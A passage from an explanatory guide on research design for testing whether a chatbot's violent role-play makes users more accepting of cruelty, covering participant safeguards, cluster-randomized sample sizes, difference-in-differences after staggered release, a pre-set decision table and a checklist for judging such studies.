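Kirk's participants received educational material every week and had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, though they used it only for technical problems. A study of violent role-play should add independent monitors who can see the results early and stop the trial if one group is doing badly. It should also exclude people in crisis, even though the findings then won't apply to them.

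The public worries most about children, but researchers can't ethically expose children to torture scenes for an experiment. They could instead test the effect of reducing exposure, by offering families a stricter filter and randomly choosing who gets it first. They could also use surveys. Przybylski and Weinstein obtained consent from both the carer and the teenager before asking about violent games.

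Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using AI to simulate young users where real participants might come to harm. A simulated 12-year-old can help auditors find out what a chatbot would say to a child, but it can't show whether a real child would become desensitized. Results from adults may not apply to children either.

### Randomizing whole communities

To test whether community norms change, researchers would have to randomly assign whole online role-play communities to the models. They would then ask members how other members of their community would react to a joke about a real torture victim.

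Members of a community tend to resemble one another, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 strangers. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between communities rather than within them. To allow for it, researchers multiply the sample size by the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of people surveyed in each community. With 20 people and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1.38. The 1,570 people needed to detect a *d* of 0.1 become about 2,170 for each model, in 109 communities.

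Surveying more people in each community reduces the number of communities needed only up to a point. With 200 people per community, each model needs 39 communities, or about 7,800 people, and surveying more people in each cannot bring the number of communities below 32. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise treats the number of groups as typically more important than the number of people in them.

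The ICC could easily be higher than 0.02. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, and people describing the same community's norms should agree more than people giving their own opinions. With an ICC of 0.10, each model needs about 4,550 people in 228 communities. Real communities also vary in size and lose members, and *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* discusses adjustments for both.

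### Watching the population

Some effects might appear only after release. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to an American vaccine database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. Incident reports would miss a gradual change in attitudes, so researchers also have to survey people regularly with the same questions.

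A staggered release can help them interpret the answers. Suppose the company releases the standard model in some regions in March and in the others in September. Between January and August, average acceptance of torture rises from 20 to 26 in the early regions and from 21 to 24 in the late ones. The estimated effect is

(26 − 20) − (24 − 21) = 3 points

This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the influence of anything that affected all the regions equally. It assumes that without the release, acceptance would have changed by the same amount everywhere. Several surveys before March would show whether acceptance had been changing at the same rate in all the regions.

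Jensen and Oster (2007), in *The Power of TV*, used this approach to study cable television in India. They compared three yearly surveys of women in 180 communities, 21 of which gained cable during that time. After cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife. Communities that gained cable between the second and third surveys had not already been changing faster than the others, which makes it less likely that an earlier trend explains the result. Jensen and Oster acknowledged that television might have taught women what interviewers wanted to hear without changing how often husbands beat their wives.

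Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results from the original data but found that the result about beating was fragile. It came from an index of six questions, and the most influential one asked about a wife who misuses household money. Jensen and Oster had described it as a question about dowry, but the survey had replaced that question because an alleged dowry murder was in the news in the state of Tamil Nadu. Without the question about money, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant. Iversen and Palmer-Jones found no effect when they looked only at whether women rejected beating in every situation.

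An outside event changed the survey's questions in that case, but events can also change the answers. A terrorist attack in one of the early regions in April could raise acceptance of torture there by 3 points, and the calculation would include that rise in the chatbot's effect. Releasing the model in many regions in random order makes such a coincidence less likely to distort the result. Researchers can also check whether attitudes changed most where people use the chatbot most, and whether answers to an unrelated question, such as one about tax fraud, changed as well.

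Population surveys are also poor at detecting effects on a small minority. If 2% of people play violent scenes and each changes by 0.1 standard deviations, the population average changes by 0.002 standard deviations. Detecting that would take nearly 4 million people in each set of regions. The surveys could detect an effect that spread far beyond the players, or one from material that almost everyone sees, such as popular videos. But if people in the late regions see those videos online before the official release there, the comparison will understate the effect.

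### Fixing the decision beforehand

Before the trial begins, the company and the researchers publish what they will do after each possible result, so that nobody can explain away an unwelcome one.

The table applies to the comparison between the standard and non-endorsing models at the delayed follow-up, with 1,710 people per group and no adjustment for first ratings. Positive values mean the standard group finds cruelty more acceptable. The researchers first check whether the difference is "negligible", using a 90% confidence interval, which is equivalent to the two one-sided checks. They use a 95% interval for the other results.

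| Result | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: the whole interval is above 0.1 | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) | Make the non-endorsing model the default and fund an independent repeat |
| Harmful, but perhaps too small to matter: the interval is above zero but includes 0.1 | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) | Make cheap changes, such as removing praise for cruelty unless a player asks for it, and run a larger study |
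| Negligible: the whole interval is between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) | Keep the standard model for adults like these, and stop claiming that eight weeks of it makes them more tolerant of cruelty |
| Inconclusive: the interval includes zero, but the result doesn't qualify as negligible | 0.055 (−0.01 to 0.12) | Claim neither safety nor harm, and recruit more people under a plan written beforehand |

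The plan for recruiting extra participants has to be set in advance, because adding people until the result looks right produces more false positives. If acceptance is clearly lower in the standard group, this result gives the company no reason to switch models. A difference that appears at eight weeks but is gone by the follow-up is temporary, though it could still matter for people who play every other day.

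The rule won't always produce a clear answer. If the true effect is 0.05, a trial of this size has about a 42% chance of finding it negligible, a 31% chance of finding it harmful, and a 27% chance of being inconclusive. Two honest teams could run the same trial and reach opposite conclusions, so an expensive or permanent restriction should wait for a second trial.

### A checklist for someone else's study

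- Which claim did the researchers test: that people feel less, accept more cruelty, think others accept it, act differently, or live in a community whose norms have changed?
- Did participants see AI output, and did anyone check what was in it?
- What did the comparison group get, and how else did it differ?
- Did the researchers randomly assign people, or whole groups if the claim is about a community?
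- Did they publish their main outcome, scoring method and smallest effect of interest before collecting data?
- Did they measure people again days or weeks after the last exposure?
- How many people dropped out of each group, and why?
- Could participants get the same material somewhere else?
- If the researchers report no effect, does the confidence interval exclude effects large enough to matter?
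- Who controlled the data, and can anyone else check it?
- Do the conclusions go beyond the people, the material and the length of exposure in the study?
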